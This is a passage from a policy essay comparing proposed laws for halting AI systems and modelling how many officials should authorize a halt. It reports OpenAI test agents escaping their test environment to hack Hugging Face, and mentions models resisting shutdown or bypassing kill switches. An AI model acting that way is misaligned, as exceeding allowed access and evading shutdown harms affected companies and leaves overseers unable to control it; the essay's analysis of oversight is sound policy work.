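The company would have to save the model's weights and its records of what the system did, warn users, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The agency would then check compliance by audit or inspection. The secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident, the decision and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for this report and gives Congress no power to end the halt.

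Lieu proposes a much larger role for Congress in nuclear decisions than in decisions to halt AI. He sponsors the House bill that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had authorized it in a declaration of war. Under his AI bill, Congress would only be informed after the secretary had acted. His office's announcement of the AI bill, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), does not mention the nuclear bill or explain the difference.

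A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary, the same official who gave the order, to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, so the company could wait up to a week after the order for a decision, and its system would stay off in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer, the bill would treat the silence as a refusal.

Only the federal appeals court in Washington would provide an independent check. The company could go there within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the secretary's answer first. The court could presumably suspend the order while it considered the case, though the bill does not address this. The bill also sets no date on which an order expires and no test for when the secretary must lift it, so a company could fix the fault and remain shut down.

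A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's revenue from the system. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might be tempted to pay the fine and keep the system running. But the secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a judge could order the company to comply.

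Even with these gaps, the procedure would be a clear improvement on the June order to Anthropic, which came without a stated test or reasons. But the bill leaves export controls as they are, so the commerce secretary could still send another company the same kind of letter.

### Would the bill have covered the July attack?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the July attack on Hugging Face and the June order, but the bill's wording makes both claims doubtful.

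OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests of hacking skill, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers test whether their models will resist being switched off and might stop testing if every bad result could lead to a shutdown.

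The secretary could best answer that the test ended when the agents escaped from it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were outside any environment OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which does not require a controlled environment. The secretary's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but a company facing a shutdown would have a respectable case. Congress could settle this by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test.

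It is also unclear whether the agents pursued an unintended goal. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The agents were trying to hack because OpenAI had told them to, but it had not told them to hack another company, and most people would call their doing so a loss of control.

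The revenue test may be a bigger obstacle. According to Broadband Breakfast, the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. An unreleased model cannot have earned $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the bill would exempt every new model until at least the calendar year after its release, even though people have little experience with how a new model behaves. A court might avoid this result by counting the company's revenue from all its large AI systems together, and OpenAI would then easily meet the test.

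Even if the secretary had won all these arguments, the order would have come too late. The secretary would not have known which company to address until July 20, when OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and OpenAI's staff had begun shutting down the test runs the day before. The bill would have given the company 15 days from July 20, until August 4, to report the incident to the government.

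A government order might have helped if OpenAI had refused to stop, or if its agents had damaged more systems after July 20. In the actual case, the bill's most useful provision would have been the duty to keep a working way to shut systems down. But that duty also covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to the test.

The June order would have been even harder to justify under the bill. Anthropic's model had done what its users asked. It had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and nobody has reported deaths or large losses. The secretary would have had to argue that getting around a model's safeguards counts as loss of control, and the work of Amazon's researchers might qualify as structured testing.

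### Leaving the switch with the companies

A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require companies to build a kill switch but would let them decide when to use it. The AI Emergency Button Act would apply to companies that sell advanced AI models in the United States, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

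Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the idea because another study could cause more delay. The next day Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

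His worry about prescription software is that such a law would cover too many products, which minimum sizes like those in the House bill would mostly resolve. A small program that checks prescriptions wouldn't reach the bill's $100 million minimum for training costs. A program built on a very large model might still qualify, because the bill also covers companies whose products incorporate such a model, if they earn $500 million from it.

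There is a good case for letting the company decide, because its engineers understand the system and can stop it without waiting for an official to find out what is wrong, as OpenAI's staff did in July. But the company loses money every hour its product is off. Under Kennedy's approach, if the company had a working switch and chose not to use it in an emergency, nobody in the government could force it to.

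Under the House bill, the company could still stop its own system, and the secretary could also order it to stop. In practice this resembles parallel authority, since either could cause a shutdown without the other's consent. The company could not restart the system on its own while an order was in force.

### The commerce secretary and federal inspectors

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. The government could impose civil or criminal penalties on a company that didn't comply. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act.

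This power would cover development and would not require an incident to have already occurred. An official who learned that a training run was producing something dangerous could stop it before anyone used the model. But the official would have to predict a catastrophe, which is much harder than confirming that a system has sabotaged its off switch. The bill would also create an under secretary for AI security and outside organizations to assess the companies, which would give the commerce secretary sources of evidence.

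If Congress passed both bills, either the commerce secretary or the homeland security secretary could stop a company's system, though on different grounds. A company that persuaded one of them not to act could still receive an order from the other. Neither bill includes a rule for what should happen if the two disagreed.

The National AI Charter Act, proposed by Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would put the decision lower in the government. It would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. Federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If any inspector could do this alone, the plan would give many officials parallel authority. An inspector already inside a company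 might notice a problem much sooner than a cabinet member, but would have less standing to resist pressure from the company or the White House.

### A pause by Congress, and a British minister's power over data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want Congress itself to impose the halt. Their plan, announced on September 3, would pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". WLRN quotes a summary that defines the term as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government.

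Of these American proposals, this one comes closest to a nationwide halt. It would apply to every developer and would not leave the decision to a single official. A pause would need majority votes in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. This process would protect strongly against a rash halt but would be too slow for an emergency that lasts a weekend. An official would also have to judge which systems met the definition, and could end up with much of the power that the bill seems to keep for Congress.

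Klaassen and Frazier cite a September Politico poll in which half of American adults thought AI development should be paused. The poll does not show whom those people would trust to begin or end a pause.

In Britain, a proposed amendment would give a secretary of state, a senior government minister, power over data centres in an AI emergency. Again one person would decide, and the decision could be challenged afterwards in the High Court. Unlike an order to a developer, an order to a data centre might not require the minister to know whose model was causing the trouble, only where it was running. It could perhaps stop a private test as easily as a public product. But it might also interrupt the data centre's other customers, and it would have no effect on a model running abroad.

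The table compares these proposals. A dash marks a point that the published descriptions leave open.

| Proposal | Who decides on a halt | Must anyone else agree? | When | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | No, but two officials must be consulted | After a covered incident | The system of the company at issue |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | – | On an imminent catastrophic risk | One company's AI development |
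| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | No government official | When the company chooses | Its own system |
| National AI Charter Act | Federal inspectors | – | In an emergency | A chartered company's system |
| Sanders–Casar plan | Congress | Both chambers, and normally the president | When the law takes effect | Development of advanced AI by all companies |
| British amendment | A secretary of state | – | In an AI emergency | Activity at data centres |

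### Objections to a government kill switch

Klaassen and Frazier object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. Their criticism is fair for the proposals as a group, which give different answers or none. The AI Kill Switch Act names the person who decides, but it is less clear about what the order could stop, since it doesn't mention training. It is weakest on when an order would be justified, because its definition of loss of control could include both a catastrophe and a common software fault.

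In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "very unlikely" that officials could immediately use such a law to solve a break-in. The July attack supports his view, since it was over before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. His objection is weaker for longer-lasting dangers, such as a company refusing to withdraw a faulty model.

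He also warns that companies might meet the government's minimum standard and stop there "as opposed to competing on safety". The Reason article compares AI to commercial drones, saying years of approvals and paperwork weakened the American industry while China came to dominate the market. Thierer adds that drones can deliver blood to remote villages in Africa but cannot legally do so in the United States. The comparison is not very good, because the AI Kill Switch Act would not require approval before a company released a model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, thinks companies with reliable shutdown tools will win more customers. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said. His prediction is plausible for a hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier, but he offers no evidence.

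Thierer's stronger point is that American law does not govern Chinese systems. A halt could leave Americans without a useful model while foreign developers carried on. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* notes that people can copy and alter downloadable model weights beyond any one organization's control, so companies would have trouble halting those models too. The German broadcaster DW adds that the law would still depend on private companies to cooperate, and that future models might be able to bypass a kill switch. These are good reasons not to expect too much from the bill, but they are not reasons to deny the government the power to stop a dangerous model running on an American company's own servers.

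His most serious worry is abuse. He considers a government kill switch for any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability" and a threat to free speech. Reason recalls a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which its supporters abandoned partly because of similar fears. The AI bill is narrower, since it covers one company at a time and allows an appeal to a court. But a president who disliked a company could press the secretary to find that an incident had occurred, and the service would be off while the judges considered the evidence. Requiring a second, more independent official to agree would reduce this danger, as would requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

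Some security specialists fear that hackers could use the switch. A commentary in the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others misuse that access. The commentary acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because the chip endangered private messages and a kill switch would not. The bill also would not give the government a key, since the company would operate the switch. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The danger would grow if the department's rules required every company to build the same mechanism, because one flaw could then let an attacker switch off every company's models.

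Lieu's office cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Kennedy's bill and Lieu's would both satisfy those voters, so the result doesn't indicate who should be able to order a shutdown.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse on January 3 and he will have to reintroduce it.

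Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a larger package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19 the bill's other sponsor, Trahan, outlined a revision that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, but its text had not appeared by late November. Her version would also preserve stricter state laws, many of which the original would override. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

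Senator Kennedy said in September that his fellow Republicans had "no appetite" for acting on AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill or the Sanders plan to advance. Jayapal's charter plan was still a framework in late November.

The bills' supporters will have more influence in January. On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their House leadership, and Moran will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety. But Democrats are expected to hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. They will also be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so for the next two years, any law that lets an official halt AI will probably need Trump's signature.

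## Does a rule that prevents wrongful launches also produce good halts?

Requiring a second official to agree makes any order rarer. That is the purpose of the rule for a nuclear first strike, but it may be dangerous for a halt to AI, because a disagreement or an unanswered phone would leave the system running. Ted Lieu's two bills are therefore less inconsistent than they look, since he would make a first strike very hard to order and a halt fairly easy.

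But officials can also order a halt when no emergency calls for it, and a rule that makes halts easier to order makes these false halts more common. A missed halt happens when officials fail to order one in time in an emergency that calls for it. To choose a rule, a lawmaker has to estimate how often each mistake would happen and how much harm it would do.

### The always/never problem

Nuclear planners face a similar choice because their weapons must always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told the Senate that this always/never dilemma is central to nuclear command.

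Measures that help with one of these aims often hurt the other. If commanders in the field may fire without asking, killing the president won't prevent retaliation, but a confused commander might start a war. A coded lock on the weapon stops the confused commander, but it also stops a sensible one who has lost contact with headquarters during a real attack. Feaver thinks the best balance changes with technology and with the enemies a country faces.

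The rule that two of a squadron's five missile crews can launch guards against a rogue crew and, as Wiese explains in the US Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, against one that tries to block an authorized launch. The rule is a compromise, because requiring votes from all five crews would give more protection against an unauthorized launch but let a single crew prevent an authorized one. The Air Force also guards against a rogue member within each crew. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two launch switches at one Cold War site were 12 feet apart, so nobody could turn both keys alone.

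For AI, "always" would mean that officials halt every dangerous system, and "never" would mean that they leave harmless ones alone. The important difference from nuclear weapons is that a dangerous AI system keeps running if nobody orders a halt, whereas no nuclear war begins that day if nobody orders a first strike. Paul Bracken compared the president to the safety catch on a gun, which should be hard to release by accident. A halt power is more like the emergency brake in a railway carriage, which any passenger can pull. The railway accepts some needless stops so that passengers can stop the train in an emergency.

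### Two signatures or either one

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) modeled how an organization's rules combine its members' mistakes. In their model, two managers evaluate investment projects, some good and some bad. Each manager judges imperfectly and tells the other only yes or no. They call the organization a hierarchy when a project needs both managers' approval, and a polyarchy when either manager's approval is enough. A hierarchy rejects more good projects than a polyarchy does but accepts fewer bad ones.

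The same reasoning applies to government orders. A hierarchy corresponds to joint authority and a polyarchy to parallel authority. Let *p* be the chance that one official, working alone, would order a halt. Two officials who must agree will order it with probability *p*². If either may act, a halt happens unless both decline, which gives a probability of 2*p* − *p*². These formulas apply whether or not the halt is needed, but a competent official has a high *p* in a real emergency and a low *p* in a false alarm.

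The model assumes that officials are honest but fallible, make mistakes independently, and are always reachable. It also leaves out the time they take to decide.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, because officials have dealt with too few AI emergencies for anyone to measure their error rates. Suppose an alarm suggests that an AI system is out of control. If the emergency is real, each official fails to order a halt with probability 0.20. If the alarm is false, each official orders a needless halt with probability 0.05.

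| Who can order a halt | Chance of missing a needed halt | Chance of ordering a needless halt |
|---|---|---|
| One official (sole authority) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Two officials who must agree (joint) | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| Either of two officials (parallel) | 0.04 | 0.0975 |
| Any two of three officials (majority) | 0.104 | 0.00725 |

Under joint authority, both officials recognize a real emergency with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so they miss 36 percent of real emergencies. They order a needless halt only if both mistake a false alarm for a real emergency, which happens in 1 of every 400 false alarms. Under parallel authority, they miss an emergency only if both fail to recognize it, which happens 4 percent of the time. But they order a needless halt in almost 1 of every 10 false alarms.

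Each probability for sole authority is exactly midway between those for joint and parallel authority. In the table, 0.20 is halfway between 0.36 and 0.04, and 0.05 is halfway between 0.0025 and 0.0975. This holds for any probability *p*, because the average of *p*² and 2*p* − *p*² is *p*.

So if only missed halts and false halts matter, sole authority is never better than both of the two-person rules. A lawmaker who worries more about missed halts should let either official act, and one who worries more about false halts should require both to agree. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the homeland security secretary alone, which would need some other justification. One person might be faster or easier to hold responsible, or there might be no second official fit for the job.

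Majority authority does better than sole authority on both kinds of mistake, because two officials who are right can outvote one who is wrong. But it requires more people to be available and to understand the evidence.

### How much worse a missed halt must be

In practice, most alarms would probably be false. Suppose 1 percent are real, so 10,000 alarms include 100 emergencies. Two officials who must agree would miss 36 of these emergencies and order about 25 false halts. If either official could act alone, they would miss only 4 but order about 965 false halts. Changing from joint to parallel authority would prevent 32 missed halts and add about 940 false halts, or roughly 29 for each missed halt prevented. Parallel authority is better if a missed halt does more than about 29 times as much harm as a false one.

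Sah and Stiglitz explain this result with a test. The two rules give different results only when the officials disagree, so a lawmaker can ask what should happen in that case. In the example, about 3 percent of disagreements concern a real emergency. If a 3 percent chance of an emergency justifies a halt, one official's alarm should be enough, because the halt should go ahead even if the second official disagrees. If 3 percent is too low, both officials should have to agree.

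The threshold of 29 depends heavily on the share of alarms that are real. If one in ten is real, parallel authority is better once a missed halt does about 2.7 times as much harm as a false one. If one in a thousand is real, the threshold rises to almost 300. Better monitoring could therefore change which rule is best, even if the officials' judgment stayed the same.

Majority authority is less sensitive to these estimates. If 1 percent of alarms are real, requiring two of three officials to agree works better than either two-person rule when a missed halt is between about 2 and 140 times as harmful as a false one. This is a considerable advantage when nobody knows the true ratio. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analyze how much agreement a committee should require, weighing the two kinds of error against each other and the benefit of a more thorough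 review against its cost.

### The same numbers for a nuclear launch

Now suppose the two officials are deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. Each refuses a justified launch with probability 0.20 and approves a wrongful one with probability 0.05. Requiring both to agree, instead of letting one decide, would reduce the chance of a wrongful launch from one in 20 to one in 400. It would also increase the share of justified launches they fail to order from 20 percent to 36 percent.

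If only 1 percent of the proposed launches were justified, joint authority would be better than the other two-person rule unless a failure to launch did more than about 29 times the harm of a wrongful launch. The same threshold applies when joint authority is compared with sole authority, because sole authority is midway between the two-person rules. For first use, it is very hard to believe that a failure to launch could be that much worse. A wrongful first strike could kill millions of people and start a nuclear war, while a president who failed to get approval could usually ask again later or use conventional weapons.

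Retaliation is a harder case. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) considers four possible outcomes when warning systems report an attack, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. If there is no attack and no launch, the result is only a close call. If the attack is real and the president responds, deterrence has failed but the country has at least carried out its threat. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once led the North American air defense command, regards the other two outcomes as disasters. Either the president is too uncertain to respond to a real attack, or the president responds to an attack that never happened.

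Failing to launch in the first few minutes of a real attack need not be final, because submarines could still retaliate later. It would be hard to show that this failure was 29 times worse than starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. But the calculation omits deterrence. An enemy who expected the two officials to disagree might be more likely to attack, which would increase the number of real alarms.

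Winnefeld would let the president order a delayed response, like the one Dumbacher describes, and cancel it if the reported attack proved false. If the attack was real and the president died, the response would still go ahead. A mistaken launch order would then do much less harm, provided someone canceled it in time. Officials can already withdraw a halt order, although they cannot undo the harm it did in the meantime.

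### When officials share the same mistake

Officials who hear the same briefing will often make the same mistake. Suppose that all three officials share a single judgment half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance that at least two of them miss a real emergency is then 0.152, halfway between 0.20 for one official and 0.104 for three independent officials, so half of the improvement over sole authority disappears.

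Shared judgment weakens the main advantage of joint authority even more. The chance of a needless order rises from 0.0025 to about 0.026, or from one false alarm in 400 to one in 38. That might be tolerable for a halt but would be alarming for a nuclear launch. The officials disagree half as often in both real emergencies and false alarms, so the choice of rule makes less difference, but the threshold of 29 doesn't change.

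In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) added shared errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model and tested it with AI systems as the judges. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions. Among the freely downloadable models, even those from different families tended to make mistakes on the same items. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.6, where 1 is complete correlation.

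Adding more judges cannot remove a mistake that they all share. Li and Hai calculate how often a majority vote would be wrong with an unlimited number of judges, each right 80 percent of the time. With most of the correlations they measured, the group would still make 21 to 90 percent as many mistakes as one judge. If the correlation were almost complete, a committee of any size would behave like a single judge.

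These figures come from AI systems, so they are not estimates of how often two cabinet secretaries would make the same mistake. But if the commerce and homeland security secretaries both relied on one agency's report about a model, they too would both be wrong when the report was. Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it seems when judges are especially likely to share errors in bad cases. The 1979 false alarm could have produced that kind of agreement.

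Li and Hai also compared simple majority voting with rules they chose according to how much worse one of the two mistakes is than the other. Choosing the rule this way achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement over simple majority voting, and allowing for shared errors achieved the rest. A lawmaker who has no good estimate of how often officials err together can therefore still improve the rule by considering which mistake is worse.

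### When nobody can reach an official

An official who is asleep, on a plane or cut off by a cyberattack can't approve anything. Suppose each official is available in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that enough officials are available to give a valid order is 0.90 under sole authority, 0.81 under joint authority, 0.99 if either of two can act alone, and 0.972 if any two of three can act together.

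These failures add to the errors of judgment. In the halt example, two officials who had to agree would now miss about 48 percent of real emergencies because at least one of them was unavailable or got it wrong. One official would miss 28 percent. Three officials, any two of whom could order a halt, would miss about 19 percent, and two officials who could each act alone would miss 8 percent.

For a first strike, a delay while someone finds the vice president does little harm and might do some good. In an AI emergency, the same delay could let a system spread to more computers. A law can reduce this problem by specifying what happens when an official is unavailable. Wellerstein reports that the nuclear proposal by Gronlund and her colleagues would return the decision to the president alone if the other two officials could not be reached within a reasonable time. That plan would allow a valid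 order whenever the president was available, but it would leave the president with no check during an attack that cut communications, which is also when a mistake is most likely.

### How officials might adapt to the rule

So far the example has assumed that officials behave the same way under every rule. Their behavior might change with the rule, and in some circumstances it should.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the chance that at least one will overestimate the action's benefits and go ahead grows with the number of people. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their calculations, four people each have about a 16 percent chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and the chance that somebody takes it is about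 half. The same problem occurs in reverse when any one person can block a useful action.

Their paper suggests that each person should imagine being the only one who favors acting. If three informed colleagues had decided against a halt, an official would have good reason to doubt her alarm. An official with parallel authority should therefore require stronger evidence to order a halt than she would if the decision were hers alone. Under joint authority, she should be slower to use her veto, because her objection matters only when the other official has decided that a halt is necessary. If officials followed this advice, parallel authority would produce fewer false halts and joint authority would produce fewer missed ones.

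Real officials could easily do the opposite. Someone who expects blame for shutting down a popular product may leave the decision to a colleague, even if the law lets either of them act. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that people who disagree about a reversible action may wastefully undo each other's decisions. Two officials with equal powers might halt and restart the same system several times.

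### Is a false halt cheap?

Officials can reverse a false halt, which may limit the harm it does. An accident on September 3, 2026, provides some evidence for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had service disruptions that morning and fixed them within two to three hours, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester warned that even short interruptions can cost businesses revenue, delay decisions and annoy customers, but he did not estimate the losses.

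The outage also suggests that a halt at one company could affect others. xAI's problems followed a failure at a data center in Memphis. Some users speculated that people who lost access to xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude had turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If they were right, an order to shut down two developers might also disable a third that the government meant to leave running.

Most firms could probably manage without AI for a few hours. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, argued in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that AI usually speeds up an application and is not yet a core part of it. A bank whose staff use a model to draft emails can write them by hand for an afternoon. But Todd Thiemann of Omdia, another research firm, said that companies now have to consider AI when they decide what to restore first after a disaster. Losing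 AI for an afternoon would disrupt a bank much more if it used AI agents to handle customers' requests.

The government's June order to Anthropic interrupted Fable 5 for much longer, 18 days, but it is a poor guide to how disruptive a wider halt would be. Fable 5 had been public for only three days (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*), so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Customers could also use the company's older models, which stayed available according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A halt covering every developer would leave them with no such alternative.

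TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses could protect themselves with a backup system that switches to another model. This would help if the government stopped one company's model, but not if it stopped them all. Small companies would find it harder to prepare. Darren Guccione of the software company Keeper Security told ITPro that they are more likely to depend on the same few advanced models. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals for Kiteworks, 79 percent said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it benefits from such worries, but a company that has never practiced stopping an agent may well not know what else would stop with it.

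A sudden AI shutdown could cause more than financial harm in hospitals and public infrastructure. A hospital that uses AI to write up notes could go back to typing them, with some delay. But if it relied on AI to decide which scans a doctor should read first, the shutdown could harm patients. Neither the September outage nor the June order shows how often this would happen.

Ordinary software failures show how quickly the loss of a shared system can spread. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that during one week in November 2026, a communications failure grounded planes for hours and a Microsoft outage disrupted email and other workplace tools worldwide. Neither was an AI shutdown, and halting a chatbot would not stop air traffic systems. But the more such services depend on AI, the more a national halt would resemble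 these outages.

A false halt could also make the country less secure. The June order took Mythos 5 away from partners who had it to defend computer systems. If officials shut down a defensive AI system during a cyberattack because they mistook its unusual activity for a loss of control, they would help the attacker.

A rough calculation shows that the choice between parallel and joint authority depends heavily on the scale of the emergency. Suppose a missed halt would let an AI system do another $100 million in damage, the amount that counts as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. With the example's error rates and 1 percent of alarms real, parallel authority is better than joint authority only if a false halt costs less than about $3.4 million. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from its models takes in that much in an hour and a half. If the missed halt would instead cause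 $100 billion in damage, parallel authority is better as long as a false halt costs less than about $3.4 billion, or about two months of the developer's revenue.

Revenue is only a rough measure of the cost. Some customers would move to a competitor, so the country would lose less than the company did. Others would lose far more than they pay for their subscriptions. Still, the calculation makes it hard to defend a single rule for every emergency. Two officials should probably have to agree when the fault is moderately expensive and the company is very large, but if thousands of lives might be at risk, it would be safer to let either official act.

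### Would rivals abroad benefit?

Adam Thierer told Reason that a kill switch law could put American developers at a disadvantage, which is also an argument about the harm false halts could do. A halt of a few hours would give foreign rivals very little advantage. A training run stopped for a day would finish about a day late if the company had saved its progress. But a halt of several months could give competitors time to catch up, and customers who switched suppliers might not return.

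Repeated short halts could do lasting damage too. A business in Germany or India that lost access to an American model because of a mistaken order from Washington would have a reason to buy its next one elsewhere. In the example, parallel authority produces almost 40 times as many false halts as joint authority, so this loss of trust would be serious if alarms were common.

Thierer's argument is weaker when the danger is real. A company does not help the United States compete with China by leaving its agents running while they break into other businesses. Foreign competition is a reason to keep false halts rare and short, but it does not show that officials should have no power to order halts.

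### When a halt should need two signatures

The nuclear rule would suit a halt that is very disruptive or hard to reverse. An order to stop every developer in the country for six months would disrupt far more businesses than an order to stop one model overnight, and the government could not give back the lost time. An order to delete a model's weights could be permanent if no copy existed. In such cases a false halt is more like a wrongful launch, and the argument for requiring agreement is much stronger. It is also stronger if the halt could endanger people, for instance because a hospital or power company had no backup.

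Joint authority also suits dangers that develop slowly, because officials who fail to agree at first can look at the evidence again. Suppose two officials review the same case on three separate days, and each review is independent. The probability that they miss a real emergency all three times is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.047, which is close to the 0.04 for a single review under parallel authority. The probability that they order a needless halt in any of the three reviews is about 0.0075, compared with 0.0975 for a single review under parallel authority.

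The reviews would not really be independent, since people tend to defend their earlier judgments. New evidence might still change the officials' minds, and they would have time to gather it if a company planned to train a dangerous model over several months. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage there in a single weekend. If two officials had disagreed on Saturday, a second review on Monday might have come too late to be useful.

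## How can one official fail, and how can several?

The error rates in the invented example are for officials who are trying to get the decision right. Real officials also have careers to protect, and anyone who would gain or lose from a halt has a reason to pressure them. An official who gives in can cause a missed halt or a false halt, just as one who misreads the evidence can. Adding officials helps with some of these pressures and makes others worse.

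### One person can refuse

If only one official can order a halt, that official's refusal is final. A secretary could refuse to halt an AI system that was breaking into hospitals, and no colleague could give the order instead.

Donald Trump's statements in 2026 show how much could depend on one person's view. Fox Business asked him in an interview that aired on April 15 whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch. He replied that "there should be", according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The institute, which opposes building AI far more capable than humans, welcomed this as support for a kill switch. The quoted reply gives little indication of who he thought should control one.

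By September, Trump was more worried about holding the industry back. On September 13 he acknowledged that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he blamed warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he said the next day that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT". On September 29 he promised, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that he thought the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation.

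In November he told leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that they had to manage very carefully. But he said the United States would not allow "anything to control and stifle" it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

Trump's September vow does not prove that he would refuse to order a halt in an emergency. A president could oppose general regulation and still shut down one dangerous system without contradicting himself, and Trump's administration had forced two models offline in June. But his statements are not enough to predict what he would do. The AI Kill Switch Act would not change this much, since he could dismiss the homeland security secretary. He could also use his veto to stop Congress from giving the power to anyone more independent. Giella (2026) reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill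 switch as Democrats take Congress* that, before the midterm elections, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

A president can have a political reason to refuse to order a halt. Trump has "staked his political capital on the AI industry's success", according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). If he ordered a halt, he would be admitting that a product he had championed was dangerous, and the order might make share prices fall the same day.

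### Capture, bribes and threats

Capture happens when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. It can happen without a bribe if an official has worked in the industry, owns shares in it, or hears mainly from its executives. Human Rights Watch (2025) complained that the Trump administration had increased its financial and political stakes in technology companies and had put AI policy under an industry leader with a personal interest in deregulation. The group opposes that policy, so its description is not neutral, but a person who profits when AI companies grow has a reason to doubt evidence for a halt.

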